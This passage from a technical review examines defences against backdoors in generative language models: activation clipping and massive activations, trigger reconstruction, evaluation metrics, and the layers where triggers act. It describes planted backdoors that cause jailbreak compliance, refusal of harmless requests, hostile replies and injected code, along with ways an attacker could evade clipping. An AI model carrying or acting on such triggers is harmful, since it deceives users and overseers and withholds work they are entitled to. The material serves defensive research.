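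Of the 24 models in the main comparison, 20 met the 2024 definition of massive activations. Qwen2.5-1.5B had a maximum of nearly 8,000 but did not meet the definition, because the median magnitude at the same token was 13.9, making the maximum only 574 times the median. In 22 of the 24 models, the maximum occurred in the residual stream, where BadActs clips.

These maxima are fairly stable. Across random subsets of 1,000 texts, their standard deviation was at most about 10% of the average. A defender could therefore estimate a model's maximum from a modest set of clean texts, if the bound leaves some margin.

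### What a three-sigma interval does to a spike

Suppose a coordinate is 1,000 at the first token of a 100-token text and close to 0 at the other 99. Its mean is about 10 and its standard deviation is about 99.5, so the range within three standard deviations of the mean is about −289 to 309.

This interval fails in two ways. It cuts the spike from 1,000 to 309, although the spike is normal and the model may depend on it. It is also so wide that almost any change at the other tokens goes unclipped. If ordinary values there have a standard deviation of 0.5, a trigger that adds 5 moves the coordinate by ten standard deviations and is still well inside the interval. Even a shift of 200 would pass, although at a typical token with 4,096 coordinates of about 0.3, it would make all the other coordinates about ten times smaller after normalization.

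The width of the interval also depends on the length of the clean texts. If a share p of the tokens have the value A and the rest are at 0, the upper bound is

A · [p + 3√(p(1 − p))]

This is less than A whenever p is below 10%, so the interval clips any spike that occurs at fewer than one token in ten. In a 4,096-token text with one spike of 1,000, the upper bound is about 47. The same model would therefore get very different bounds from short prompts and from long documents.

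Cutting a spike to 31% of its size may do less damage than setting it to zero. If two coordinates spike at the same token, the three-sigma rule shrinks both by the same factor. RMS normalization then rescales the hidden state, so the next layer would receive nearly the same input as without clipping. However, the late layers could still add −2,600 to cancel a spike that clipping had reduced to 800, which would leave a new spike of −1,800. The removal experiments tested only replacing spikes with zeros or averages, so they don't show how much harm a partial cut would cause.

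BadActs uses the three-sigma interval only to flag inputs and searches for narrower bounds for clipping. If the model depended on the spike, that search would probably preserve it, but the interval would have to span about 0 to 1,000. The model would keep working, but clipping would give that coordinate almost no protection at ordinary tokens.

Outlier features mainly create the second problem. If a coordinate is −60 at three quarters of the tokens and 0 at the rest, the three-sigma interval runs from about −123 to 33. Clipping to this interval changes no normal value, but it also leaves large shifts unclipped.

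### Bounds for different tokens

The most direct fix is to compute separate bounds for the first token and for all others. In the example, the first token would have an interval around 1,000, and the others would have one from about −1.5 to 1.5, so clipping would reduce a shift of 5 in those tokens.

This should work well for LLaMA2-13B, whose massive activations occur only at the first token. LLaMA2-7B would need another exception for the first full stop or line break. Other models are harder to handle. In LLaMA2-70B, numerals in dates or years can produce massive activations, so a defence that treated these spikes as signs of a trigger would react to harmless dates. Owen and colleagues also found massive activations on words such as "polished", "mass" and "cold" in Falcon-7B and two Gemma 3 models. A list of special tokens from a small clean set would miss many of these tokens.

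A more flexible rule would allow two ranges for each affected coordinate, one for ordinary values and one around the spike's mean, and would move any other value to the nearer range. Owen and colleagues' experiment gives this some support. They replaced only the massive values, using two averages for each spike, one for the first position and one for all later positions, and perplexity hardly changed. But they didn't test clipping ordinary values at the same time. Even with this rule, an attacker could train a trigger to produce a value inside the second range.

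### Exempt coordinates, quantiles and wide bounds

A defender could instead leave the few extreme coordinates alone and clip the rest. The best evidence for this comes from quantization, which stores numbers in fewer bits. In the simplest 8-bit scheme, one scale with 127 steps on each side of zero has to cover every value. If it covers a spike of 2,600, the steps are about 20 apart, and values near 0.2 round to zero. A smaller scale would preserve the ordinary values but clip the spike, and the three-sigma interval involves the same tradeoff.

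Dettmers and colleagues avoided it by storing the outlier coordinates in 16 bits and everything else in 8. For a model with 13 billion weights, their best scheme using only 8 bits raised perplexity from 12.45 to 13.47, while the mixed version kept it at 12.45. At most seven coordinates needed 16 bits. This suggests that a model can tolerate small errors in most coordinates if a few are exempt. But clipping with narrow bounds could do more harm than rounding, because clipping always pulls values inward, while rounding errors go in both directions.

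An attacker who controlled training could also exploit the exemptions by routing a backdoor through an exempt coordinate, which is not clipped. An attacker who only poisoned some of the data would have less control over which coordinates the backdoor used.

A few extreme values barely affect quantiles, which makes quantiles attractive for setting bounds but is a disadvantage when those values are massive activations. The first token of a 4,096-token text makes up 0.024% of positions, so a bound at the 99.9th percentile would reflect ordinary values and cut a spike of 1,000 to perhaps 1 or 2. That is nearly the same as setting the spike to zero, which broke LLaMA and Mistral models. Quantile bounds would be safe only if spiking tokens were exempt or had separate bounds.

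Wide bounds avoid this damage. *Sable* (2026) describes a system for proving that a language model computed its output correctly. The system requires certain internal values to stay within fixed ranges. For example, the limit on an input to the MLP's activation function is 25% above the largest value seen during calibration. Across about 3.45 million prompt tokens from three standard test sets, no value left its permitted range in any of three Qwen models. The system also clamps some values at the first position of a text, and for two Qwen3 models this changed neither the predictions on Wikipedia text nor the answers to a set of mathematics problems. Such bounds are harmless because they almost never act on normal text, but for the same reason they would stop only triggers that produced more extreme values than any clean input.

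### Clipping somewhere other than the residual stream

Clipping inside the MLP might avoid the problem. The MLP expands a hidden state into a longer list of neurons and then projects that list back to the original size. Raman and colleagues compared removing massive values just before and just after this projection.

| Model | Unchanged | Set to zero before the projection | Set to zero after the projection |
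|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-13B | 4.36 | 4.37 | 1.3 million |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 6.94 | 7.15 | 21,601 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.52 | 6.64 | 71,836 |
| LLaMA3.2-3B | 5.57 | 6.24 | 1.1 million |

These are perplexities on Wikipedia text. Raman and colleagues also replaced the values with a mean, and the results were almost as bad after the projection. That doesn't contradict the earlier experiments, because Raman and colleagues used the mean of all the values in the layer, which is close to zero, rather than the spike's own mean.

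Clipping before the projection did surprisingly little harm. Raman and colleagues report that it also eliminates the spikes that would otherwise appear in the residual stream, yet other teams found that LLaMA models fail without those spikes. A defender should therefore confirm the result before relying on it. The harm also varied with the text. On web pages, LLaMA3.2-3B's perplexity rose from 10.8 to 14.8.

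Clipping here would also limit only what the MLP adds to the residual stream. A trigger could still act through attention, which copies information from the trigger's tokens to later ones. No result shows how much a typical backdoor depends on the MLP or on attention.

Another option is to limit movement in one direction instead of in each coordinate. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) does this to keep text fluent when steering a model, which means adding a vector to its hidden states to change its behaviour. For a direction v of length 1, the method computes the projection s = h · v, clamps it to a chosen range to get ŝ, and corrects the hidden state accordingly:

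h′ = h + (ŝ − s)v

This changes the hidden state only along v, but a spike can still distort the measurement. If v has a weight of 0.02 on a coordinate that reaches 2,600, that coordinate adds 52 to the projection. The defender would first have to know which direction the backdoor uses, then either exclude the spiking tokens or choose a v with no weight on the affected coordinates.

A developer could also train a model without the extreme values. Kaul and colleagues did this by adding 1 to the denominator of the attention formula, so that a head's attention weights no longer have to sum to 1, and by using a different optimiser, the algorithm that updates the model's weights. The resulting models performed as well as standard ones and degraded much less under simple 4-bit quantization of their weights. Perplexity rose from 16.3 to 17.1 in one of them, compared with a rise from 7.7 to over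 190,000 in Llama2-7B. Models like these would probably be easier to clip, but a defender who receives a finished model can't choose how the vendor trained it.

### The closest test in a generative model

No published experiment seems to have tested classifier-style clipping against a backdoor in a generative model. The removal and quantization studies suggest that clipping every coordinate to a narrow range of ordinary values would ruin some models, while bounds that allow for the spikes could probably leave most of them usable. They don't show whether these safer bounds would stop a backdoor.

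The nearest experiment concerns jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model give harmful answers that it would normally refuse. Gao, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Shaping the Safety Boundaries*, replace a coordinate x with

x′ = α · tanh(β(x − μ)) + μ

where μ is an average over harmful prompts that the model normally refuses. The result always lies within α of μ, so this is a smooth form of clipping. It leaves values near μ almost unchanged only if αβ is close to 1. An automatic search chooses α, β, the share of coordinates to change and the layers where the defence acts, which are mostly early and middle ones.

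On Vicuna-7B, the defence raised the refusal rate from 4% to 100% for a jailbreak that adds an optimised string of characters to the prompt. Refusal rates with the defence were lower, at 44%, 58% and 76%, for three other attacks that produce more natural prompts. Answers to ordinary questions averaged 3.33 for quality on a five-point scale with the defence and 3.28 without it. Range limits can therefore change what a generative model writes without making it noticeably worse at other tasks.

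This result doesn't carry over directly to clipping every token. Gao and colleagues define an activation as the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, where the spikes of the first token don't appear. This may explain why they found activations to be roughly normally distributed. The search for α and β uses examples of successful jailbreaks, whereas someone defending against an unknown backdoor has no triggered examples. The defence works by moving the model back toward refusing, and it does worse on models with weaker safety training. If a backdoor makes a model insert a security flaw into a program a user legitimately asked for, refusing would block the flaw, but the user would not get the program.

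## What takes the place of the target label when the output is free text?

A classifier's defender can recognise a successful attack because the attacker's target output is one of a known list of labels. A generative model has no such list, so its defender needs another way to define the attack and check whether a defence has worked.

### Two assumptions about labels

The term "target label" implies that the attack sends triggered inputs to one label, or at most a few, and that the defender has a finite list of every label the model can give. Free text mainly undermines the second assumption. An attacker who makes a chatbot reply with one fixed insult still has a single target, but the defender can't find it by checking every possible reply.

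In *Neural Cleanse* (2019), Wang, Yao and colleagues rely on both assumptions. They reason that a backdoor makes one label abnormally easy to reach. For each label t, they search for the smallest patch that makes the network give nearly all clean images that label. The patch has a pattern Δ and a mask m, whose values run from 0 (keep the pixel) to 1 (replace it), so a patched image is

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

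The search minimises

loss(t, f(x′)) + λ · |m|

where the loss is the classification error for label t and |m| is the sum of the mask's values. A label whose patch is much smaller than the others is the probable target. To decide what counts as much smaller, they divide each patch's distance from the median size by 1.4826 times the median of those distances. They flag a small patch if the result, its anomaly index, is above 2. All six backdoored networks in their main tests had an index above 3, and all the clean ones were below 2.

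The search requires the list of labels, and comparing sizes works only if most labels have no backdoor. One experiment put several backdoors in a classifier for 43 traffic signs. The comparison became unreliable once more than eight labels had their own trigger, because small patches were no longer unusual, but the search still recovered the triggers. Even when all 43 labels had a backdoor, training the network to ignore every reconstructed patch cut the average attack success rate (ASR) to 2.8%.

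The comparison also fails when the list is very short. With two labels, as in a binary sentiment classifier, both patches are equally far from the median, so the index is always 1/1.4826, or about 0.67, and the test can never flag a backdoor.

*Backdoor Inversion in Neural-Activation Space* (2025) also looks for the target class, but reconstructs the backdoor in the network's activations instead of its pixels. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CEPA*, describe a detector of this kind in detail. For each possible target t, they look for small image changes δ_x that produce label t and also move the activations f(x) of an internal layer by roughly the same vector μ. They minimise

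mean over x of [−log p_t(x + δ_x) + λ‖f(x + δ_x) − f(x) − μ‖²]

where p_t is the probability of label t. They alternate between adjusting the image changes and setting μ to the average movement. Without a backdoor, different images need different changes, so the movements vary widely and their average is small. With one, the movements are similar and μ is unusually long. On CIFAR-10, the length of μ in the fifth layer gave the true target an anomaly index of 7.1 to 27.5 for four kinds of trigger, including the chessboard pattern. The index for a clean network was 0.5.

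This detector doesn't require knowledge of how the attacker inserts the trigger, but it repeats its search for every class. The search took 2 hours for ten classes and 40 hours for 100, whereas training the ten-class network took 20 minutes. Li, Wang and colleagues suggest that a language model's replies could be classed by sentiment, or as censored and uncensored. However, they tested only image classifiers, and the usual outlier test wouldn't work with only two classes.

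### Defences that need only the list

MMAC limits the margin of every class, so it doesn't assume a single target. Wang and colleagues tested it on attacks that move each class to the next one, which makes all ten classes targets. MMAC cut the ASR of the chessboard trigger from 89.6% to 2.4% and restored the true label for 85.7% of triggered images. With only one target class, the same trigger still succeeded 26.2% of the time after MMAC was applied. MMAC may work better with ten targets because the network has to recognise the true class in order to pick the next one, so the trigger can't overwhelm the evidence for that class.

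BadActs doesn't use a target label either. Its detector needs no labels, but its clipping bounds depend on the logits and the clean accuracy. Yi and colleagues found that clean accuracy falls as the detector flags more inputs, and is lowest when they clip every input.

| Method | Assumes few target labels | Use of the list of labels |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse, finding the target | Yes | Finds a patch for each label and compares their sizes |
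| Neural Cleanse, repairing every label | No | Finds a patch for each label |
| CEPA | Yes | Finds a shared movement toward each label and compares them |
| MMAC | No | Limits the margin of each label |
| BadActs, detection | No | None |
| BadActs, clipping | No | Compares logits and checks accuracy |

### From ten classes to a vocabulary

A language model's vocabulary is the closest thing it has to a list of labels. Llama 2 generates each token from a vocabulary of about 32,000. A defender could try to apply MMAC by treating each token as a class.

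The part of the MMAC objective that preserves the logits on clean inputs would carry over to language models, because they compute a logit for every vocabulary token at each position. With a 32,000-token vocabulary, a 200-token answer has 6.4 million logits, compared with ten for a ten-class classifier, but comparing them is still feasible and doesn't require knowing the correct answers.

The penalty on margins is much harder to transfer. MMAC uses 50 artificial inputs per class, so it needs 500 images for CIFAR-10 but would need 1.6 million prompts for this vocabulary. It would also have to regenerate those prompts as the caps changed. Finding each prompt would be harder than finding an image, because tokens can't change gradually.

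Trigger reconstruction has a similar problem. Neural Cleanse took 14.6 seconds per label on a network that recognises 1,283 faces, or 5.2 hours in total. At that speed, testing 32,000 tokens would take more than five days, and at CEPA's speed on 100 classes, it would take about a year and a half. A language model is also far larger than these networks. Better engineering could reduce the time, and Wang, Yao and colleagues cut the 5.2 hours to 1.3 by stopping unpromising searches early.

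Even if the method were faster, a large margin would be harder to interpret in a language model. In an image classifier, an extreme margin suggests overfitting, but a language model correctly predicts many tokens with large margins, such as the second half of a famous name or the closing bracket in a line of code. Limiting the largest margin of every token could weaken these predictions while hardly affecting a backdoor whose output is ordinary words.

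The harm also lies in the whole response. Each token in `print("pwned")` is harmless by itself, and the line is correct if the user asked for it. Listing every possible response is impossible, because there are about 10^901 sequences of 200 tokens. A backdoor also doesn't have to control every step. If the trigger makes a reply begin with "Sorry", the rest of the refusal can follow from the model's ordinary training, with the same margins as in any other refusal.

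*UNICORN* (2023) expresses the classifier assumption in terms of activations. When the part of the activation vector that the trigger controls is close to a particular value, the model gives the target label regardless of the rest of the vector. A language model that stayed in such a state would write the same token forever. For a backdoor to produce a sentence, each token has to depend on both the backdoor and the text written so far.

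### A formal comparison

Li and Kim define the two kinds of backdoor side by side. Let I(x, k) be the input x with the trigger k inserted. In a classifier, the attacker chooses a label b and wants

Pr[f(I(x, k)) = b] ≈ 1 for every x

In a generative model, the attacker instead chooses a distribution over whole replies, p_adv(y | x), and wants the model's own distribution p to match it:

KL(p(· | I(x, k)) ‖ p_adv(· | x)) → 0

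KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions. The main difference from the classifier is that p_adv depends on x. The attacker may want one reply to a question about films and a different one to a request for code.

The definition of the attack success rate changes as well. For a classifier, it is the probability of b on triggered inputs. For a generative model, it is

ASR = mean over x, k and y of E(y, x, k)

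where y is a reply that the model generates, and E is 1 if the reply shows the attacker's behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. The formula leaves E open. A researcher has to supply it, perhaps as a search for a phrase, a trained classifier or a human reader, and the reported ASR depends on that choice.

If the attacker wants the same fixed reply to every prompt, the two definitions nearly coincide. Fine-tuning on poisoned examples minimises the divergence in the opposite direction from the one that Li and Kim write, KL(p_adv ‖ p). When p_adv gives all its probability to one reply b, this is equal to

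−log p(b | I(x, k))

If a backdoor always produces the same reply, the whole reply serves as the label in the usual training loss of a classifier. Such a backdoor is therefore close to a classifier backdoor with a very long label.

Li and Kim list five difficulties for defenders of generative models:

- The defender can't list all the outputs.
- The effect of a trigger can depend on the prompt.
- The backdoor is spread across many parts of the network.
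- Removing neurons damages the model's writing, so the defender has to fine-tune it afterwards.
- Attention changes with each new token, which makes abnormal patterns harder to recognise.

The size of the output space and the dependence on the prompt follow from the definitions, while the other difficulties are empirical claims. Li and Kim also say that one trigger can cause hostility, refusal or harmful text depending on the prompt. They give each model only one of the behaviours they study, so their experiments don't test this.

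### The attacks that recent papers share

Li and Kim use a set of attacks that also appears in other recent work on generative models. The set covers three behaviours. In sentiment steering, the trigger makes the model give hostile replies such as "You are stupid!" In targeted refusal, the model refuses a harmless request. In code injection, the model adds a malicious line to a program. The tests use `print("pwned")` as a stand-in for that line.

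The suite combines sentiment steering and refusal with five ways of using triggers. The table shows each attack's success rate, in percent, on LLaMA-2-7B-Chat without a defence.

| Attack | Trigger | Sentiment steering | Targeted refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | "BadMagic" at a random position | 59.3 | 98.9 |
| VPI (virtual prompt injection) | "Discussing OpenAI" at the start | 13.7 | 74.0 |
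| Sleeper | "Current year: 2024" at the start | 4.3 | 63.3 |
| MTBA (multi-trigger) | One of these three phrases, chosen at random | 3.5 | 95.8 |
| CTBA (composite trigger) | All three phrases, at separate positions | 60.0 | 78.0 |

Code injection uses "BadMagic" and succeeded 67.4% of the time on the smaller of two code-writing models.

Three of the five sentiment attacks barely work even before the defense, so reducing their attack success rate to zero shows little. The average over all five, only 28.2% before the defense, makes it hard to see that these three are so weak. The refusal attacks are a better test. All the triggers are fixed phrases, including the Sleeper trigger, which mentions the year but doesn't require the model to work out what year it is.

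In these tests, the type of behaviour partly takes the place of a classifier's target label. Li and Kim fitted a repair to a sentiment-steering backdoor that used the BadNets trigger. The same repair cut the ASR of CTBA sentiment steering from 60.0% to 5.0%, although that attack uses a different combination of phrases. But it cut the ASR of BadNets refusal only from 98.8% to 84.3%. Changing the behaviour mattered much more than changing the trigger, so a defender who doesn't know the trigger may still need to guess what the backdoor does.

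### Loss, divergence and marker tokens

The simplest replacement for the label is the language-modelling loss, the average of −log p over the tokens of a reference text. On clean text, it shows whether a defence has damaged the model's writing but gives no direct information about the backdoor.

Measuring the loss on the attacker's own output would be more relevant, but averaging over all tokens can hide a change that affects only a few. Suppose the malicious line takes up 5 tokens of a 200-token program, and a defence raises the loss on each of those 5 by 4. Each of them becomes about 55 times less likely, but the average loss over the program rises by only 0.1.

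*Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) provides indirect evidence from a related problem, finding the training examples that caused a backdoor. Ranking the examples by their influence on the answer's logit gave an area under the precision–recall curve of 0.872, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.481 when ranking by influence on the response's loss. Removing the top 10% of examples ranked by the logit method cut the ASR from 80.9% to about 5%. However, the logit method requires knowing which answer to track, and someone facing an unknown backdoor doesn't know that.

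Another option is to measure how far the trigger moves the model's output. If x′ is the triggered version of a prompt x, the divergence between the two distributions over whole replies is a sum over steps:

KL(p(y | x′) ‖ p(y | x)) = Σ_t mean over y_<t of KL(p(y_t | x′, y_<t) ‖ p(y_t | x, y_<t))

Here y_<t is the part of the reply before token t, and the mean is over replies to the triggered prompt. A researcher can estimate the sum by generating replies and comparing the two next-token distributions at each step. This covers whole responses without listing every possible one, and it reflects any kind of change in behaviour.

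The calculation requires each prompt with and without its trigger, so it suits researchers who plant their own backdoors. A defender who could remove the trigger from a prompt could just use the cleaned prompt. A large divergence can also be harmless, since adding "in French" to a request should change almost every word of the reply. When the trigger is a situation, such as the year, the correct answer may change with it.

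A defender who doesn't have the trigger can still measure the divergence between the clipped and original models on clean prompts. This could replace the logit comparison that BadActs uses to set its bounds. But bounds too wide to clip anything would give zero divergence, so the defender still needs some reason to narrow them.

Some researchers replace the target label with the opening tokens of a reference output. To study a backdoor that switches replies to French, *LLM Forensics* (2026) uses the first two tokens of a reference French continuation to measure how strongly the model favours French over English. It then estimates how much each internal feature contributes to this preference. The paper warns that a feature in a late layer can score highly because it helps produce French words, even if changing it doesn't control the backdoor. Its examples are three features in layer 31 of one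 model, which ranked among the top 20 on 92%, 92% and 68% of prompts. A measure based on opening tokens would also miss a backdoor that inserts a malicious line after a normal opening.

### When the attacker's reply is a fixed sentence

In *Backdoor Attribution*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to contain three kinds of backdoor. The first makes the model label world news as sport, the second makes it refuse any request that begins with "Current year: 2024", and the third makes it comply with harmful requests that contain "SUDO". They used 1,000 training examples for each model and poisoned a tenth of them.

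Researchers find the attention heads that carry a backdoor by replacing a head's output on a clean prompt with its average over triggered prompts, then measuring how much more likely the attacker's output becomes. *SafeSeek* (2026) describes this as measuring the effect on the "target backdoor label", a term that fits when the attacker's output is fixed.

Yu and colleagues then try to disable the backdoor by either setting the most important heads to zero or building a vector from those heads' outputs and subtracting it from one hidden state. They report that removing about 3% of the heads cuts the ASR by around 90%, and that subtracting the vector can lower it to 0.39%. For the refusal backdoor, the ASR counts only replies that contain the exact sentence "I am sorry. I cannot help with that."

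### What the models wrote instead

In 2026, an independent researcher repeated the refusal experiments on both models and examined the replies that no longer contained this sentence. The test used 256 triggered prompts that were not in the fine-tuning data. Another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, graded each reply:

- Good: an appropriate and accurate answer.
- Strange: an appropriate answer with irrelevant material or minor typos.
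- Wrong: a false answer, or one that ignores the question or an instruction.
- Refused: a refusal or an invented excuse.

The ASR results were close to the original ones, but the grades led to a very different conclusion. After 32 heads of the Llama-2 model were set to zero, about 99% of the replies were still refusals, so the success rate was about 1%. Only 65% to 70% of the replies contained the exact sentence, which made the method appear to work about 30% of the time. In 58 of the 256 replies, the model wrote some variation on "We are sorry" instead.

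Yu and colleagues themselves measured an ASR of 69.5% in this case, so their headline reduction doesn't apply to this backdoor in Llama-2, even when the ASR counts only the exact sentence. The model has 1,024 attention heads, so 32 is about 3% of them.

To assess the subtracted vector, the researcher defined a behavioural attack success rate:

BASR = 1 − (share of good answers after removal) / (share of good answers expected without the backdoor's effect)

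If half the replies become refusals in different words, the ASR is 0% but the BASR is 50%. The table shows the results of subtracting the vector, and its two success columns give the reductions in ASR and BASR.

| Model | Success by ASR | Good answers expected | Good answers after subtraction | Success by BASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 95% | 65.6% | 30.5% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 75% | 73.8% | 20.7% | 28% |

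For Llama-2, subtracting the vector lowered the BASR from 100% to 54% (1 − 30.5/65.6), which removed 46% of the backdoor's effect on answer quality. This 46% is the nearest equivalent to source accuracy for free text, because it measures how often triggered prompts get a proper answer, adjusted for the mistakes the model would make anyway.

The choice of measure also changed which layer looked best. By ASR, layer 20 was the best layer for subtracting the vector in Llama-2. But 69.5% of the replies there were "Sorry. I can not help with that.", which is nearly the attacker's sentence without its first two words. Layer 11 produced about ten times as many good answers and less than half as many refusals. The 95% and 46% in the table therefore come from different layers. Only about 3% of the answers at layer 20 can have been good, so a defender who chose that layer by ASR would have had a success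 rate of only around 5% by BASR.

Removing heads also made the models worse on prompts without the trigger. In Qwen, removing two heads started to degrade normal answers but did not yet clearly affect the backdoor. Both models also started refusing some harmless requests.

A peer reviewer of the original paper raised the same concern, noting that getting the ASR to zero is trivial if the model no longer has to be useful. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, the retitled version by Yu, Zhou and colleagues for ICML 2026, still reports success only by ASR in its abstract.

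The reproduction has one author, covers one fixed-output backdoor in two fairly small models, and relies on a model to judge the replies. The researcher graded 280 replies by hand and disagreed with the judge on 24, then concluded that the judge had been wrong in 13 cases and their own grade in 11. No second person checked those decisions. Even so, a judge error rate of about 5%, plus a sampling error of about three percentage points, is far too small to explain a fall from 95% to 46%.

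Other behaviours would need different grading criteria. After a jailbreak backdoor is removed, the model should refuse harmful requests, so counting every refusal as a failure would reverse the result. For code injection, a grader would have to check that the program does what the user asked and that the malicious line hasn't returned in another form.

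## At which layers and tokens should an intervention act?

A BERT classifier predicts its label from one hidden state, so correcting that state corrects the label. A generative model with 32 layers computes about 8,000 hidden states for a 50-token prompt and a 200-token reply, and a defender has to choose which of them to edit.

### A triggered prompt, step by step

Suppose a backdoor makes a 32-layer model refuse any request that begins with "Current year: 2024", and a user types that phrase and then asks for the names of three rivers.

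1. At each layer, the model computes a key and a value for every prompt token from that token's hidden state. An attention head compares the current token with the keys of that token and all earlier ones to set its attention weights, then adds up the values using those weights.
2. The heads copy information about the trigger to later tokens, including the last token of the prompt.
3. Later layers turn this information into a high score for the first word of the refusal. The model computes the score from the last prompt token's final hidden state.
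4. The model appends the new word and computes hidden states for that token alone. It keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a store called the KV cache, and the new token's heads read from this cache at every layer.
5. The model repeats step 4 until the reply ends.

For one head, the output at token t is

o_t = Σ_(s ≤ t) α_ts · v_s

where v_s is the value of token s and α_ts is the attention that token t gives it. If a defender edits the hidden state of token s after layer ℓ, its keys and values change only from layer ℓ + 1 upwards. Those for layer ℓ and below stay in the cache unedited, and every later token can still read them.

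| Edit after layer ℓ at | What it can stop | What it can't stop |
|---|---|---|
| The trigger tokens | Heads above layer ℓ copying the trigger | Copying at layer ℓ or below, for the whole reply |
| The last prompt token | A malicious first word | Later tokens reading the trigger from the cache |
| Each generated token | Malicious words after the first | A malicious first word, which comes from the last prompt token |

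Editing the trigger tokens also requires knowing where they are, and a defender who knows that could simply delete them.

An edit to the last prompt token can affect more than the first word of the reply, because the token's edited keys and values stay in the cache. The new first word also influences what follows. If the reply begins "Three rivers are", the model will probably go on to name them. But a backdoor that adds a malicious line halfway through a program doesn't depend on how the reply begins, because when the model reaches that point, its attention heads can still read the trigger from the cache.

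### How the trigger's signal reaches the last token

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) traced this process in Gaperon-8B, a 32-layer model whose developers planted a harmless backdoor during pre-training. Three Latin words (nine tokens) switch the model's output from English to French.

They used activation patching. They ran the model on a triggered prompt and saved its activations, then ran it again with noise in place of the trigger, so that it went back to English. Restoring one saved activation in the second run shows how much that activation contributes:

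recovery = (D_patched − D_noise) / (D_trigger − D_noise)

D is the average next-token logit over a set of French tokens minus the average over a set of English tokens.

When they restored the last token's hidden state, recovery rose most steeply around layers 4 and 5. They conclude that attention heads in layers 3 to 7 move information about the trigger into that token. No head accounted for more than about 3% of the effect, and the ten strongest together for only 20% to 25%, so removing a few heads would do little. The last layer's MLP, which turns the signal into a preference for French words, accounted for about 62%.

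They also ran the test in reverse, corrupting the last token's hidden state at a single layer of a triggered run. Replacing it with activations from a run with common English words in place of the trigger removed about 95% of the preference for French. This worked at all three layers they tested this way (5, 15 and 31). From layer 28 onwards, corrupting the other eight trigger tokens had almost no effect.

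The last token looks like a good place to act partly because the experiment's prompts end with the trigger, so the last prompt token is also the last trigger token. In a chat, the question often comes after the trigger, and the signal could spread over many tokens. The experiment also tests only the next token, so it doesn't show whether the model would read the trigger from the cache again when generating later tokens. Corrupting the last token's hidden state sometimes made the model write nonsense, because that state also holds everything else the model needs to choose the next word.

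The signal there is also hard to find. Kulumba and colleagues trained classifiers on hidden states from ordinary text to distinguish French from English. In layers 17 to 26, these classifiers labelled the triggered hidden states as English, although those states still carried the signal that would produce French.

*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studied the same family of models at three sizes, from 1 billion to 24 billion weights. It compared the real triggers with fake Latin phrases of the same length and found that the trigger signal forms within the first 7.5% to 25% of the layers. Three to six of the ten heads most important for the trigger were also among the ten most important for choosing a language in ordinary text. Removing the shared heads made the models worse at predicting German, both after the trigger and after ordinary German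 text. A defender who deletes these heads would therefore damage a normal ability along with the backdoor.

### Early MLP layers in small models

In *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, Lamparth and Reuel (2023) made an early attempt to locate a backdoor in a generative model. They replaced the output of one attention or MLP module at a time with its average over inputs without the trigger. In a three-layer toy model, replacing the output of any one of the three MLPs removed the backdoor.

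They then fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers and 355 million weights, to write toxic text after a three-word phrase. This backdoor was weak, with an attack success rate (ASR) of 29%. Replacing the MLP in layer 2, 3, 4 or 6 lowered the ASR to between 13% and 19%, while replacing an attention module in layers 2 to 8 left it between 23% and 29%. Replacing the first layer's MLP lowered the ASR to zero but also made the text incoherent. Replacing modules from layer 9 onwards had little effect.

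Lamparth and Reuel conclude that early MLPs matter most, but some of their results suggest that the backdoor is more distributed. Replacing the MLPs in layers 2 and 3 together left an attack success rate (ASR) of 12%, hardly better than the 13% for layer 3 alone. In another test, they kept one MLP's weights fixed while fine-tuning the model on the poisoned data. The ASR was 12% to 14% whether they fixed layer 2, 13, 16 or 22, although the later layers had seemed unimportant in the finished model.

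### Attention heads and the backdoor vector

Yu and colleagues looked for the backdoor in larger models with three tools: a probe, a score for each attention head and a vector.

The probe is a small classifier that predicts from the last prompt token's hidden state whether the prompt contains the trigger. It was 90% to 100% accurate at every layer. A probe trained at one layer usually worked on neighbouring layers too, and a probe trained at any layer above 17 worked well on the others above 17. The signal therefore seems to change form in the lower half of the model and then stay much the same. But the probe's accuracy doesn't show that the backdoor uses this signal. The hidden states of a model with no backdoor would probably also encode whether a prompt begins with "Current year: 2024". Training the probe also requires triggered prompts, which a defender usually doesn't have.

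The head score measures how much one head can promote the attacker's reply y′ when the prompt x contains no trigger:

score = P(y′ | x, head replaced)^(1/n) − P(y′ | x)^(1/n)

Here n is the number of tokens in y′, and "head replaced" means setting the head's output at the last prompt token to its average over 96 triggered prompts. Yu and colleagues averaged the score over clean prompts. Most heads scored close to zero. For the refusal backdoor in Llama-2, replacing the output of the highest-scoring head, in layer 30, raised the refusal's per-token probability by about 20%.

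The vector is the sum of the average outputs of the 32 highest-scoring heads. Yu and colleagues subtracted it from the last prompt token's hidden state at one layer, and also added it on clean prompts to imitate the trigger. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) in percent, and the vector columns give the results at the best layer for subtracting and the best layer for adding.

| Model | Backdoor | No change | 8 heads set to zero | 16 heads | 32 heads | Vector subtracted | Vector added, no trigger |
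|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Mislabelled news | 100.0 | 95.2 | 29.0 | 9.7 | 1.6 | 48.4 |
| Llama-2-7B | Fixed refusal | 100.0 | 99.2 | 98.4 | 69.5 | 4.7 | 66.0 |
| Llama-2-7B | Jailbreak | 75.8 | 11.7 | 7.8 | 3.5 | 0.4 | 85.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mislabelled news | 91.9 | 85.5 | 59.7 | 30.7 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fixed refusal | 100.0 | 87.5 | 82.4 | 90.6 | 25.0 | 48.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Jailbreak | 78.9 | 77.3 | 66.8 | 54.3 | 55.9 | 26.6 |

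Removing 32 heads cut the attack success rate by 90% or more in only two of the six cases. The vector did better in five of the six, although it changes only one hidden state. Editing one token can therefore influence a whole reply.

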